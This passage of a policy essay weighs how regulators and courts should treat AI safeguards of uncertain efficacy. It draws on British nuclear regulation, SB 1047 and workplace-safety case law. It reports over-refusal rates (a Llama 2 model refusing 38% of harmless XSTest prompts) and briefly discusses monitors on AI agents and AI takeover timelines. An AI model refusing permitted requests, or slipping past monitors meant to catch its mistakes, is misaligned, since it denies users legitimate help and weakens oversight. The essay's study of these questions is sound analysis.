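Anthropic set the standard for its own delay and judges for itself whether it has met that standard, so the delay was not a fixed limit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. Other critics think slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who eases off the accelerator when he ought to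 stop the car.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under a safety case, the developer must stop unless it can show that the system is safe. When the evidence is poor, a safety case would therefore stop development, while Amodei's rule would let it continue.

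### Showing that a limit is met

To prove that it is below a limit, a developer has to know what its safeguards do. Suppose that a model without safeguards would have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and that the limit is 1 in 10 million, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The safeguards must then remove a share of the risk equal to

1 − limit / p

which is 99.99%. In the earlier example, the developer only had to know whether its filter removed more than 4%. An estimate of 15% to 70% settled that question, but it would be no use here.

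Testing can't easily supply the missing precision. Even if all attacks were equally dangerous and the test attacks were a fair sample of them, the developer would need to run about 30,000 without one getting through to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would. Real attackers are not a fixed population to sample from, and the ones who succeed are likely to be the most capable. Two safeguards that each removed 99% of the risk would together remove 99.99% only if their failures were unrelated, so that figure would be wrong if one trick could defeat both.

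A fixed limit therefore requires much better knowledge of efficacy than the cost test does. Its supporters can reply that it also gives developers a strong reason to pay for better tests, or to build a system whose safety is easier to demonstrate. Regulators who favour judgement and precaution already suggest adding an unproven safeguard but giving it no credit. With a limit in force, a developer that can't show what its filter does must calculate the risk as if the filter weren't there. The risk then stays at 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the limit, and the developer can't release the model.

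This reply is sound but limited. A strict limit can give the same result despite wide disagreement about p, since a developer with no proven safeguards is over the limit whether the unprotected risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. But the developer can still try to show that the unprotected risk is below 1 in 10 million. If the regulator accepts that, the developer needs no safeguards, so the no-credit rule has no effect. The dispute is then about what the model can do, and the main worry is missed abilities. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block models, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment.

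One way to avoid the problem is to limit something that an auditor can measure. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, with independent auditors verifying the figures. A company could prove compliance without knowing how well any safeguard works, but whoever sets the cap would still need some idea of its effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

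A strict limit can also block the release of a safe model, which may deprive the public of medical advances and the developer of profits. Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator can set a less strict limit to allow for large benefits or expensive mitigations. The regulator then still weighs costs and benefits, but does so once, in advance, instead of leaving it to a company with a finished model to sell.

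## The view that costly measures need proof of benefit

People who think safety regulators already ask for too much worry mainly about lost benefits. A safeguard that achieves nothing still takes up engineers' time and delays a useful product, and it is hard to drop once a regulator expects it. On this view, the more burdensome a measure is, the better the evidence for it should be before anyone has to adopt it.

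### Britain's nuclear review

The fullest recent statement of this view is about nuclear power. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, John Fingleton, who used to run Britain's competition authority, reported to the prime minister on behalf of a taskforce of five that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was central to the decline (Fingleton, 2025). He argues that the system punishes failure but can't reward success, so inspectors and companies both play safe. He suspects that other industries have the same problem.

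Two of Fingleton's case studies come from the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a Hitachi-GE design already in use abroad. The reactor's spent fuel pool is on the operating deck, as is normal for the type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing as relevant good practice a 30 cm limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a very different design. The alternatives included a second lifting system and a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure, which would have meant redesigning the whole site. Fingleton judges these ideas grossly disproportionate and says some would have increased the risk. The original design was eventually accepted, after a lot of time and money had been spent.

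In the other case, Hitachi-GE added high-efficiency air filters to two ventilation systems. Fingleton puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year, and under the standard model each millisievert adds 0.005% to a person's lifetime chance of a fatal cancer. The filters would therefore lower that chance by about 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure. At the £1.3 million per death that Rushton used for pipelines, that reduction is worth less than a penny per person. If a million people each got the full reduction, the filters would be worth £6,500 a year, and a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending up to £65,000 a year. Fingleton calls the change expensive but doesn't give its price.

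Even £6,500 may overstate what the filters are worth. The standard model assumes that radiation does the same harm per unit at tiny doses as at large ones, but some critics think that very small doses do no harm. Nobody has to settle that disagreement to reject the filters, because they are worth very little even if the standard model is right. An AI developer usually can't argue this way about a safeguard against a major disaster. If such a safeguard might remove between 0% and 60% of an expected loss of £50 million a year, it could be worth anything from nothing to £30 million a year.

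The case studies are also better evidence that the test was applied badly than that the test itself is bad. By Fingleton's own account, the ramps failed the gross disproportion test, and the air filters probably did too. Outsiders can't easily check either case because he left out references to the supporting evidence, partly so that contributors could speak openly.

### How requirements pile up

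Fingleton's complaint about ratcheting is more persuasive. When a new plant includes some extra protection, its safety case becomes a source of good practice. Companies and inspectors then treat the protection as compulsory, so the next plant has to match it. Demands rise over time "with no clear link to an increase in risk". Companies go along because they expect adding a control to be easier than arguing that they don't need it. Some newcomers also worry that arguing would damage their reputation with the regulators.

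The same thing has happened to numerical targets. ONR's benchmark for the public's exposure in normal operation was 0.02 millisieverts a year. It came from dividing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death by a 5% chance of death per sievert. A transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times that dose, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine. When ONR's principles were updated in 2006, several dose targets came down because operators had cut the industry's average doses, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

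Money spent this way can't be spent on anything else. Fingleton's most striking example comes from environmental law rather than ALARP. Fish protection at the Hinkley Point C power station has cost £700 million. Modelling by its developer, EDF, suggests the measures would save about one salmon every twelve years, along with up to 528 twaite shad a year and a few other fish. By contrast, removing a weir from the River Monnow cost £100,000 and reopened 160 kilometres of habitat. The comparison is a fair warning about waste, though the low estimate for Hinkley came from EDF, which has to pay for the measures.

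AI safeguards can accumulate in a similar way. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies are often expected to adopt the state of the art, so when one company adds a new filter, its rivals may be expected to add it too. Suppose a developer has ten filters, each of which wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they block nearly 5% of harmless requests. The tenth filter adds about as many mistakes as the first but probably stops far fewer attacks, because the other nine already catch the easy ones.

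### Six factors instead of gross disproportion

Fingleton's Recommendation 8 would replace the gross disproportion test with one of proportionality, for which regulations under the 1974 Act would list six factors:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from ministers or regulators
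- whether the measure might prevent a "desirable activity", wholly or partly

He argues that the case law is inconsistent, since older judgments require gross disproportion but Lord Mance later called the phrase an "unjustified gloss". He reports that in nuclear practice the disproportion factor is 10 for risks at the edge of being unacceptable and 1 for broadly acceptable risks. His change would therefore make the most difference to larger risks.

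The sixth factor departs most from the present test, under which only the duty-holder's own sacrifice counts. Fingleton notes that ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society. Under his test, an AI company could cite what its users would lose from a safety measure.

None of the six factors covers how well the measure works. A measure has to be proportionate to the *risk*, as in Asquith's wording, so a regulator could still demand an almost useless safeguard against a grave danger. Fingleton wants companies to use cost-benefit analysis more, which would take efficacy into account, but the proposed legal test doesn't require such analysis. He also doesn't propose moving the burden of proof, so an accused company would still have to show that a measure was not reasonably practicable, though it would have less to show.

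### From the review to the regulators

The government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle but, as Burges Salmon's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) points out, did not adopt all of them as written. Recommendation 8 is an example. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that nuclear employers could tell what it meant in practice, but they did not promise to abolish the test. They planned to consult by the summer and finish before the end of 2026, while keeping the existing level of protection for workers and the public.

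Ministers also promised an expert panel to report by June on what "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" should mean for nuclear risks. The panel was not to revise the radiation model, the legal dose limits or the tolerability framework itself. At the end of September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that some of the promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. It found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026).

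A separate Nuclear Regulation Bill is planned. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (July 2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, warns that enacting Recommendation 8 could change the test for every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act. The change could reach AI companies if it amends the Act's general test, but not if the new definition is limited to nuclear employers.

ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. It consulted on a new edition of its principles for inspectors from 27 July to 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date for the final version. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), renames the lower risk boundary from an "objective" to a "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not seek further improvements. ONR stresses that these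 levels are not targets, which answers one of Fingleton's complaints. But he wanted ministers to direct that such low risks normally count as ALARP, and the draft leaves the operator's legal duty unchanged even where inspectors would not seek improvements.

The relief applies only if the estimate of the risk is credible. Where knowledge of a risk is uncertain, inspectors may focus on the hazard itself, meaning what could go wrong and how badly. ONR would ask less of an operator if somebody has shown that the risk is small, but not if the risk can't be estimated. In late September ONR also published a policy on relevant good practice. Wangmo reports that the policy describes relevant good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

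Critics have in turn demanded evidence from the reformers. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) summarises them as arguing that the reform "rests on assumption, not evidence". The challenge is reasonable, since the review's case studies are hard to check, but it is mostly about whether to build reactors at all.

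### The American proposal

The United States has gone further by moving away from the requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. This requirement is part of the international system of radiation protection, and ONR regards it as broadly equivalent to ALARP. Fingleton notes that a 2025 presidential order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator, signalled a move away from both ALARA and the standard radiation model. The Commission proposed to drop ALARA in 2026.

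British ministers have kept the principle and are trying to change how people apply it. Keeping it matters most for cheap measures. Without a duty to reduce doses below the legal limit, an operator whose neighbours receive 0.9 millisieverts a year, under a limit of 1, could ignore a £500 change that would halve the dose. Nobody doubts that such a change works, so lack of proof is no reason to drop the duty to make it. The demand for proof makes more sense for expensive measures with tiny or doubtful benefits, and a cost test can already rule out many of those.

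### The argument over SB 1047

California had a similar argument about AI in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance", which legislators softened to reasonable care that August.

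Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected that developers can't predict every use of their models and that the shutdown rule would discourage people from building on openly released ones. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful applications and leave the technology alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a related point that March in the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud. They concluded that defences often belong outside the model, for example in the systems that scan incoming email. If they are right, an expensive safeguard inside the model may do less good than a cheap one outside it.

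Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, while smaller models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do. The developer Anthropic had told him that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Supporters couldn't quantify the harm the protocols would prevent, nor could opponents quantify the innovation the bill would deter. A duty of reasonable care would have left courts to weigh the harm against the innovation case by case, after a harm or when the state sued. California's later law, SB 53, mostly avoids the problem by making companies publish what they do. Publishing costs much less than a safeguard and should produce some of the missing evidence.

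### What safeguards cost users

Safety measures burden users most visibly when a model refuses a harmless request. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger and colleagues tried to provoke such mistakes by writing 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming. A version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. The rate in ordinary use would have been much lower, and a result from 2023 is weak evidence about current models. But people who ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons, including nurses and security engineers, are the most likely to meet such refusals, and an average over all users hides this.

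Filters also use computing power, which makes the service slower or more expensive. In 2025 Anthropic reported that one set of filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used about 24% more computing power. A developer can measure both figures within days by switching the filters on for part of its traffic.

Delay costs more, but the amount is harder to estimate. If a new model would be worth £12 billion a year to its users beyond what they pay, a six-week delay costs them about £1.4 billion. The loss is smaller if they can use a rival's model in the meantime, and smaller still if the new model is only slightly better than the old one. Releasing a model without testing it also has costs if the company later has to withdraw it.

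### The formula with a factor of 1

The earlier calculations for the £20 million filter left out losses to users that don't reduce the developer's income. If those losses are U pounds a year, and the law counts them, the developer must install the filter when

C + U ≤ k × p × L × e

Suppose the service answers a billion harmless requests a year and the filter refuses one in 200. If each refusal costs the user £2 in time and trouble, U is £10 million a year. The expected loss from the disaster, p × L, is still £50 million a year.

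| Costs that count | Break-even efficacy, k = 10 | Break-even efficacy, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's £20 million | 4% | 40% |
| The developer's £20 million and the users' £10 million | 6% | 60% |

With a factor of 10, the engineers' range of 15% to 70% is still enough to decide the result in both rows. With a factor of 1, if every value in the range is equally likely, the average is 42.5%, so the filter just passes when only the developer's costs count. If the engineers lower the bottom of the range from 15% to 5%, the average falls to 37.5% and the filter fails. If the users' losses also count, the filter fails with either range.

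A factor of 1 therefore makes efficacy much more important, and efficacy is what AI developers know least about. A high factor allows a regulator to decide even when the evidence is poor, though it can look like a crude bias towards safety.

Demanding *proof* of benefit is stricter still. A developer that only has to adopt measures that are almost certainly worth their cost can judge a filter by the lowest estimates of its benefit, and refuse it even if it would do more good than harm on average. Fingleton asks for proportionality, which doesn't require proof. People who cite his review to argue that AI companies should adopt only proven safeguards go well beyond it.

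### Who could supply the proof

Proof of benefit may be missing because nobody has looked for it. The developer controls most of what a researcher would need to measure a safeguard's effect: the model, the records of attempted misuse, and the ability to switch the safeguard off for comparison. Outsiders can attack the finished product, but they usually can't tell which safeguard stopped them or how many real attackers gave up. If a company can skip an expensive measure because its benefit is unproven, the company may save money by not studying it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar objection, arguing that regulation should first aim to produce evidence about AI's risks, because high standards of proof can otherwise become a reason for doing nothing.

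To produce the Hinkley estimate, EDF had to catch fish, fit them with chips and put 96 sensors on its water intakes. A regulator could make AI developers do comparable work on their safeguards. It could require cheap measures straight away, and let a company postpone an expensive one only while the company ran a test that outsiders had agreed was fair. This would meet much of Fingleton's concern about waste without rewarding companies for not knowing whether their safeguards work.

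However, a trial of a filter on part of the traffic will show its wrongful refusals and extra computing costs within weeks, but will almost never show that it prevented a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance, because the disaster probably would not have happened during the trial anyway. Asking for proof before a developer spends a lot of money is reasonable for fraud or spam, where the developer can count harms with and without the filter. For rare catastrophes, evidence of cost will nearly always arrive before evidence of benefit, so a strict demand for proof would tend to rule out expensive safeguards whether or not they worked.

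## How courts have treated doubt about whether a precaution works

Courts have often decided cases in which nobody could show that a missing precaution would have helped. The outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof, and British, Australian and American law place it on different parties. None of the leading cases is about software, and only a few were decided on how well a precaution works, but they give a fair idea of how a court might treat an AI safeguard whose effect nobody has measured.

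### Props that would only partly have worked

*Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), a House of Lords decision, is the leading British example of a company that left out a precaution and won. A man in a gypsum mine was killed by a roof fall caused by "slickenside", an unusual geological condition that nobody knew how to detect before a fall. It was much like the glassy slant that killed Joseph Edwards. The regulations required the owner to make the roof of every travelling road secure so far as was reasonably practicable. The company tapped its roofs to find loose rock but didn't prop them. The claimant argued that the company could have propped them all, and that "reasonably practicable" meant no more than "practicable".

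The judges rejected this argument. Lord Reid's reasons survive in a summary by the UK Supreme Court, which discussed the case in 2011. He accepted that an owner must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable", and gave four reasons why propping would have been:

- The danger was very rare.
- Propping would have been expensive and troublesome, though not prohibitively so.
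- Props would not have given anything like complete protection.
- Props would have given the miners a false sense of security.

In the formula C ≤ k × p × L × e, the first reason concerns p, the second C, and the third e, which Asquith's scales in *Edwards* had left out. The fourth is a way a precaution can do harm, as in the earlier example, where a developer felt reassured by a filter and doubled its users. Lord Reid weighed all four together, so it isn't clear whether he would have excused the company on the third alone.

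*Marshall* is of limited help to a developer that does not know whether a precaution works. Lord Reid thought, on the evidence, that the props would work only partly, and he knew roughly why they would fail. A developer could rely on his reasoning if it left out a filter because tests had shown it to be weak, but without any tests it would be asking the court to assume that the filter was weak.

Two other judges in the case also took approaches that allow courts to consider efficacy. Lord Oaksey agreed with a lower court that an owner need only do what appears "necessary and sufficient" on the best assessment possible just before the accident. Lord Keith doubted that comparing the risk with the sacrifice was enough to settle the matter. Lord Oaksey's approach is especially useful when efficacy is uncertain, because the best possible assessment can be rough.

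### Showers and dermatitis

Eighteen years later the same court, the House of Lords, heard *McGhee v. National Coal Board* (1972, usually dated to its publication in 1973), in which doctors couldn't say how much a precaution would have helped. McGhee, a labourer at a Scottish brickworks, normally emptied pipe kilns. On a Thursday in March 1967 his employer sent him to empty brick kilns, where the work was much hotter and dustier. There were no showers, so he cycled home each day covered in sweat and brick dust. By Sunday his skin was badly irritated, and he turned out to have dermatitis.

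By the time the case reached the House of Lords, the Coal Board admitted that the work had caused McGhee's dermatitis and that it should have provided showers. It denied only that the lack of showers had caused the disease. The doctors agreed that washing straight after work would have materially reduced the risk, but none would say that it would probably have prevented the dermatitis. McGhee's own expert, asked about the effect of having no showers, said that "one cannot give a percentage figure for such things". The Scottish courts had therefore rejected his claim.

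All five Law Lords found for McGhee. Lord Reid saw no substantial practical difference between materially increasing the risk of an injury and materially contributing to the injury. Lord Wilberforce was more open about making a policy choice. He thought it something of a fiction to infer that the missing showers had caused the disease, since the medical expert had refused to do so. But somebody had to suffer from the gap in the evidence, and he thought it should be the employer, who had created the risk. Lord Simon added that otherwise the employer could ignore its duty "with impunity".

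Lord Salmon tested the lower courts' approach with invented figures. Suppose that workers have a 90% risk of dermatitis without showers and a 52% risk with them. On the lower courts' approach, an employer who provided no showers would escape liability, because a worker would probably have fallen ill even with showers. If the risk were 60% without showers and 48% with them, the employer would have to pay. The showers remove 42% of the risk in the first case and only 20% in the second, so the employer would escape liability for leaving out the more effective precaution. Lord Salmon said that such results would not make sense.

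The issue in *McGhee* was causation in a claim for damages, that is, whether an admitted failure had caused a particular man's illness. The case did not change what precautions an employer must take, or decide that a company must adopt one whose efficacy is unknown. The courts had found a duty to provide showers because washing was standard practice in industrial medicine and the experts agreed that it reduced the risk.

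The case does show that a duty can exist without a figure for e. Everyone knew that e was large enough to matter, and that was enough to create a duty to provide showers, which were ordinary and cheap. For many AI safeguards, however, people disagree about whether e is large enough to matter.

Lord Kilbrandon also gave an example in which the employer would win. If an employer fails to supply safety belts, but it is certain that the injured man would not have worn one, the failure did not contribute to the accident. A developer might similarly argue that a missing monitor made no difference because nobody would have read its alarms, but it would then be admitting that it had also failed to have someone read them.

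Later judges have limited *McGhee*. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby received too much oxygen and lost most of his sight, but the loss had several other possible causes. The House of Lords would not assume that the oxygen had caused it. Someone who claimed that a chatbot's weak safeguards had led to a fraud or an attack might have the same difficulty, because the criminal could have found the same help elsewhere.

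### British prosecutions

HSE reminds its inspectors that in most criminal trials a jury should convict only if it is sure of the defendant's guilt. Section 40 of the 1974 Act is an exception because it puts the burden of proof on the accused. The leading case on section 40 is *R v Davies* (2002), which the Court of Appeal describes in detail in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021).

Davies ran a plant hire firm. A reversing JCB crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death, and a jury convicted him after the judge told them that he had to prove his defence on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not. He appealed, arguing that this conflicted with the presumption of innocence. The judges agreed that section 40 made an inroad into the presumption. They accepted that a defendant "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists", because a jury might be unsure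 whether he could have done more and convict him anyway. But they thought the inroad was justified, for these reasons among others:

- People who choose to run a regulated business accept the controls that come with it.
- The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard was breached.
- The facts needed for the defence should be within the defendant's own knowledge.
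- In complicated cases the defendant may be the only one with the relevant expertise.

The last reason fits AI developers well. The third reason has the same weakness as the minister's defence of section 40 in 1975, because a developer may not know how much harm its monitor would prevent. The judges in *Davies* did not consider a defendant who looked for the relevant fact but could not find it.

Defence lawyers came close to raising the point in 2021. A care home company and one of its directors faced trial after a resident died from scalding bathwater. The prosecution said the bath's temperature control valve was the wrong type, had not been serviced and was defective. The company's lawyer argued that it was unfair to make the defendant prove what was reasonably practicable, because that is an objective matter and does not depend on what the defendant knows. The Court of Appeal refused to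 reopen the question because the House of Lords had already approved *Davies*. Only the Supreme Court or Parliament could now change the rule, even though individuals can be imprisoned for up to two years for these offences, which they could not be when Davies was convicted.

The House of Lords gave that approval in *R v Chargot* (2008), which also settled how little the prosecution has to prove. According to Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse*, Shaun Riley, an employee of Chargot Limited, died in January 2003 while driving a dumper truck. There were no witnesses, according to Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011). The companies argued that the prosecution had to identify and prove what they had done wrong.

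The House of Lords disagreed. According to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors (2008)* (2008), a case note from an association of criminal lawyers, the prosecution only had to prove that the employer had not achieved the result the Act requires, which is safety. It didn't have to prove any specific breach, though it had to give the defendants fair notice of the case against them. The companies then had to show that they could not reasonably have done more. Lord Hope added that the Act is aimed at material risks, not "trivial or fanciful" ones.

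A British prosecutor does not have to name a precaution or show that it would have worked. If an AI agent exposed warehouse workers to a material risk, the prosecutor could prove the risk, and the employer would then have to explain why it had no monitor. In practice, prosecutors say what they think was missing, and both sides usually call experts to argue about it. But if the experts can't agree and the jury is undecided, the employer loses.

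### What foreseeability adds

An employer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have expected the danger. In *Austin Rover* (1989), a contract cleaner died in a flash fire in a sump beneath a paint-spraying booth at a car factory. The cleaners had broken safety rules that their firm had agreed with Austin Rover. An inspector prosecuted Austin Rover under section 4 of the 1974 Act, which covers premises where people other than the occupier's employees work. The House of Lords held that the company was not guilty, because it could not reasonably be expected to guard against misuse it had no reason to foresee.

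The summary in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* gives the relevant factors as the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of preventing it. Like Asquith's list, it does not include efficacy as a separate factor. Foreseeability helps a defendant who had no reason to expect the danger, but not one who expected it and doubted that the precaution would work.

AI developers will usually be in the second position. They know that people try to get round refusals, because they pay testers to do it. A developer might argue that one very unusual attack was unforeseeable, but it could hardly say that about attacks in general, so it would have to argue about the safeguards instead.

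### Australia

Australian prosecutors have to prove much more. The main authority is the High Court of Australia's *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012), a case from Victoria. Victoria has its own safety statute, which lists relevant factors similar to those in section 18 of the model Act.

Baiada, a chicken processor, hired one firm to catch chickens on farms and load them with a forklift, and another to truck them to its plant. In December 2005, the catchers' supervisor let an unlicensed man use the forklift. When the truck driver, Mario Azzopardi, went to help him free a stuck stack of crates, another stack fell and killed Azzopardi. The prosecution said that, among other things, Baiada should have had a system for keeping people away from the forklift. Baiada called no witnesses and argued that it had done enough by hiring experienced contractors.

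The jury convicted Baiada, but the trial judge had not told them that the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that hiring the contractors was not enough. An appeal court let the conviction stand, mainly because safety instructions would have cost very little and the necessary precautions were common sense. The High Court of Australia quashed the conviction and ordered a new trial because no jury had properly considered one of Baiada's two main defences.

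Four of the judges said it is not enough to show that an employer could have taken a step and that the step "might have had some effect" on safety. The duty covers reasonably practicable steps, not every possible one. This general remark matters more for AI than the result does, because "might have had some effect" is about as much as anyone can say for many AI safeguards. However, nobody in the case doubted that keeping people away from a moving forklift would protect them. The dispute was about whether Baiada should have left this to its contractors, so the court did not have to decide how much evidence of efficacy is enough.

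New South Wales law used to be closer to British law. Until the state adopted the model Act in 2012, employers had to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. An employer that had not adopted an untested safeguard could therefore have lost a case in 2011 and won a few years later on the same evidence.

### The American general duty clause

The United States has detailed safety rules for many kinds of work. Where no specific rule applies, the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The clause protects employees but not the public.

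The leading case arose from the death of a foreman, O. C. Smith, on a building site. According to Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, Smith was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when its engine stalled on a ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled over the edge and landed on him. The company already had a policy against riding on equipment, so the government had to argue that the company should have enforced it better.

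In 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington set aside the finding against the company. The court thought the company might well have been able to do more, such as training and supervising its staff better. But the government had to specify what the company should have done and show that these steps were feasible and likely to be useful. Its lawyers had produced no evidence of that. The court thought it unfair to punish an employer for failing to take steps that nobody had identified until after the hearing.

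The American rule is almost the opposite of the one in *Chargot*, which lets a British prosecutor prove the risk and wait for the employer's explanation. An American inspector has to propose a precaution and defend it, so if the only proposal is an untested monitor, the case may fail even though the danger is obvious.

The government doesn't need a controlled trial, though. In *SeaWorld of Florida v Perez* (2014), the same court considered the death of Dawn Brancheau, a trainer whom a killer whale had dragged into its pool. The government said SeaWorld should have used barriers or kept its trainers at a minimum distance from the whales during shows. The court agreed by two votes to one. SeaWorld already took extra precautions with that whale, and after Brancheau's death it kept trainers out of the water during shows with its other whales too. The majority treated these practices as good evidence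 that the measures were feasible and would help.

It was also easy to see why the precaution would work, since a whale can't seize someone it can't reach. An American inspector could probably prove in the same way that an AI agent should not have had access to a machine it didn't need. It would be much harder to prove that a second AI model would have noticed the agent's mistake in time. When the government has the burden of proof, employers are more likely to have to adopt measures whose effect is obvious than measures that need testing, even if some of the latter work very well.

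### One monitor under different rules

Suppose a company lets an AI agent direct the forklifts in its warehouse. A monitor could check each instruction and stop any forklift that was about to hit someone. The company decides not to buy it, and a forklift injures a worker. At trial, the experts agree that the monitor would have removed either 60% of the risk or none of it, but they can't tell which.

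The table shows how sure a court would have to be that the monitor worked, assuming that the monitor was cheap enough to be required if it worked and that the laws were otherwise the same.

| Type of case | Who must prove it | Standard of proof | Company loses if the chance that the monitor worked is |
|---|---|---|---|
| British prosecution | The company | More likely than not | 50% or more |
| British negligence claim | The injured worker | More likely than not | More than 50% |
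| US general duty clause | The government | More likely than not | More than 50% |
| Australian prosecution | The prosecution | Beyond reasonable doubt | Close to 100% |

If the experts put the chance at exactly 50%, the company loses in a British prosecution and wins everywhere else. Only the burden of proof explains the difference, because the monitor and the evidence are the same in every case. If new evidence raises the chance to 60%, the company also loses in the United States and in a British negligence claim, but still wins in Australia. Britain and the United States therefore differ only when the evidence is evenly balanced, at least on paper. Australia differs from both over a much wider range because its standard of proof is so high.

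In real trials the burden of proof matters more than the table suggests, because it also decides who pays for experts and tests. If nobody produces evidence about the monitor, the company loses in Britain and wins in the United States. Evidence could often be missing in AI cases, since the company has most of the relevant records and an American inspector might struggle to get them.

The table also assumes that the court treats "the monitor worked" as a fact that somebody has to prove. A court could instead ask whether the monitor was worth its cost, given what the company knew before the accident. Suppose the monitor cost £20,000 a year, injuries cost an expected £40,000 a year, and the disproportion factor is 10. If the monitor is equally likely to remove 60% of the risk or none of it, it removes 30% on average and saves an expected £12,000 a year. Multiplying that by the factor justifies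 spending up to £120,000 a year, so the company should have bought the monitor even though it might have been useless. The court would not need the burden of proof to resolve the doubt about whether the monitor worked, because the 30% average already accounts for it.

This second approach is closer to what judges have said. Asquith and Lord Oaksey both looked at what the owner could judge before the accident. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), an English negligence case, the judge said that employers must balance the risk against the "probable effectiveness" of the precautions as well as their expense. A precaution can have probable effectiveness even if nobody is sure it works. But somebody still has to give the court a reason to think that 60% and zero are equally likely, and if nobody does, the side with the burden of proof loses the point.

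### Doubt that a test could have settled

A company that could have tested whether a monitor works but didn't seems more blameworthy than one that had no way to find out. British judges have come closest to saying this in the Court of Appeal decision *Harris v BRB (Residuary) Ltd & Anor* (2005).

Robert Harris worked on trains for about 25 years and lost some of his hearing because of the noise. For much of that time the noise was between 85 and 90 decibels. British Rail's medical staff had put the chance of hearing damage over a career at 6% to 8% at 85 decibels and 15% to 17% at 90 decibels. British Rail made its staff wear ear protectors in engine rooms but banned them in drivers' cabs. Its managers worried that drivers wearing them might not hear warnings such as detonators, small explosive charges that railway workers place on the track. They also thought that drivers might refuse to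 wear the protectors.

The trial judge thought these were adequate reasons and dismissed the claim, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision and awarded Harris £10,000. British Rail's records showed that those at a 1980 meeting had agreed that drivers would hear detonators through earmuffs, and that a safety officer there had called for a trial to see whether drivers would wear them. British Rail never ran the trial and never investigated whether drivers might miss warnings. Lord Justice Neuberger thought that its managers had either failed to act on what they had said or decided that paying claims would be less trouble.

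British Rail had argued that the precaution might not work and might create a new danger, which was close to Lord Reid's last two reasons in *Marshall*. It lost because it could easily have checked both points and hadn't. A developer would be in a similar position if it rejected a monitor because it might miss too much, or might make engineers careless, without having tried it for a few weeks.

British Rail also argued that Harris should lose because he couldn't show exactly how much noise made the work dangerous. Neuberger replied that when evidence is missing, it is normally wrong for a court to "shelter behind the burden of proof". He made an exception where decisive evidence would clearly have been fairly easy to get and there was no good reason for its absence. This exception is close to the distinction between doubt that a test could settle and doubt that it couldn't. But he was discussing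 an injured man's evidence of his exposure to noise, not a company's evidence on a precaution, and he warned against generalising.

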